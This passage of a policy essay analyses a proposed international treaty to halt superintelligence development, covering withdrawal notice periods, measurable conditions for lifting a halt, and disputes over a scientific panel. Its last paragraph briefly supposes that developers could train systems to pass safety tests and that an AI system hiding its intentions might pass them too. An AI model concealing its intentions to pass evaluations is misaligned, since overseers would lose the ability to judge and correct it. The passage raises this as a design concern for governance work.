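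A long notice period gives the other parties time to respond, but only if the departing state stays under inspection until the period ends. Three months, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would be very little time when a state could resume developing the technology almost at once. Twelve months is better, but it has a drawback that Scher and colleagues do not discuss. If the United States became convinced that China was secretly training a superintelligence, it would have to wait a year before it could lawfully train its own, and hand over its chips in the meantime. A government that foresaw this might refuse to join, or ignore the clause in a crisis.

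Measurable conditions for ending a halt would make it harder for governments to invent new reasons to keep it. The Bering Sea treaty uses the weight of fish, but safety has no agreed unit. Governments could instead require that AI systems pass certain tests, that independent teams fail to make them misbehave, or that a named panel of scientists vote by a stated majority that control methods work. They could write these conditions before anyone knew which country would benefit.

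The more exact the test, the easier it would be to pass without being safe. Developers would train their systems to do well on it, and a system that hid its intentions might also pass. A panel could take this into account, but governments would fight over who sat on it, and they would have to decide what happened if it never reached a majority. If the halt continued by default, scientists who wanted it to be permanent would only have to keep voting no. If it ended by default, the technology would be released even though half the panel thought it might kill everyone.
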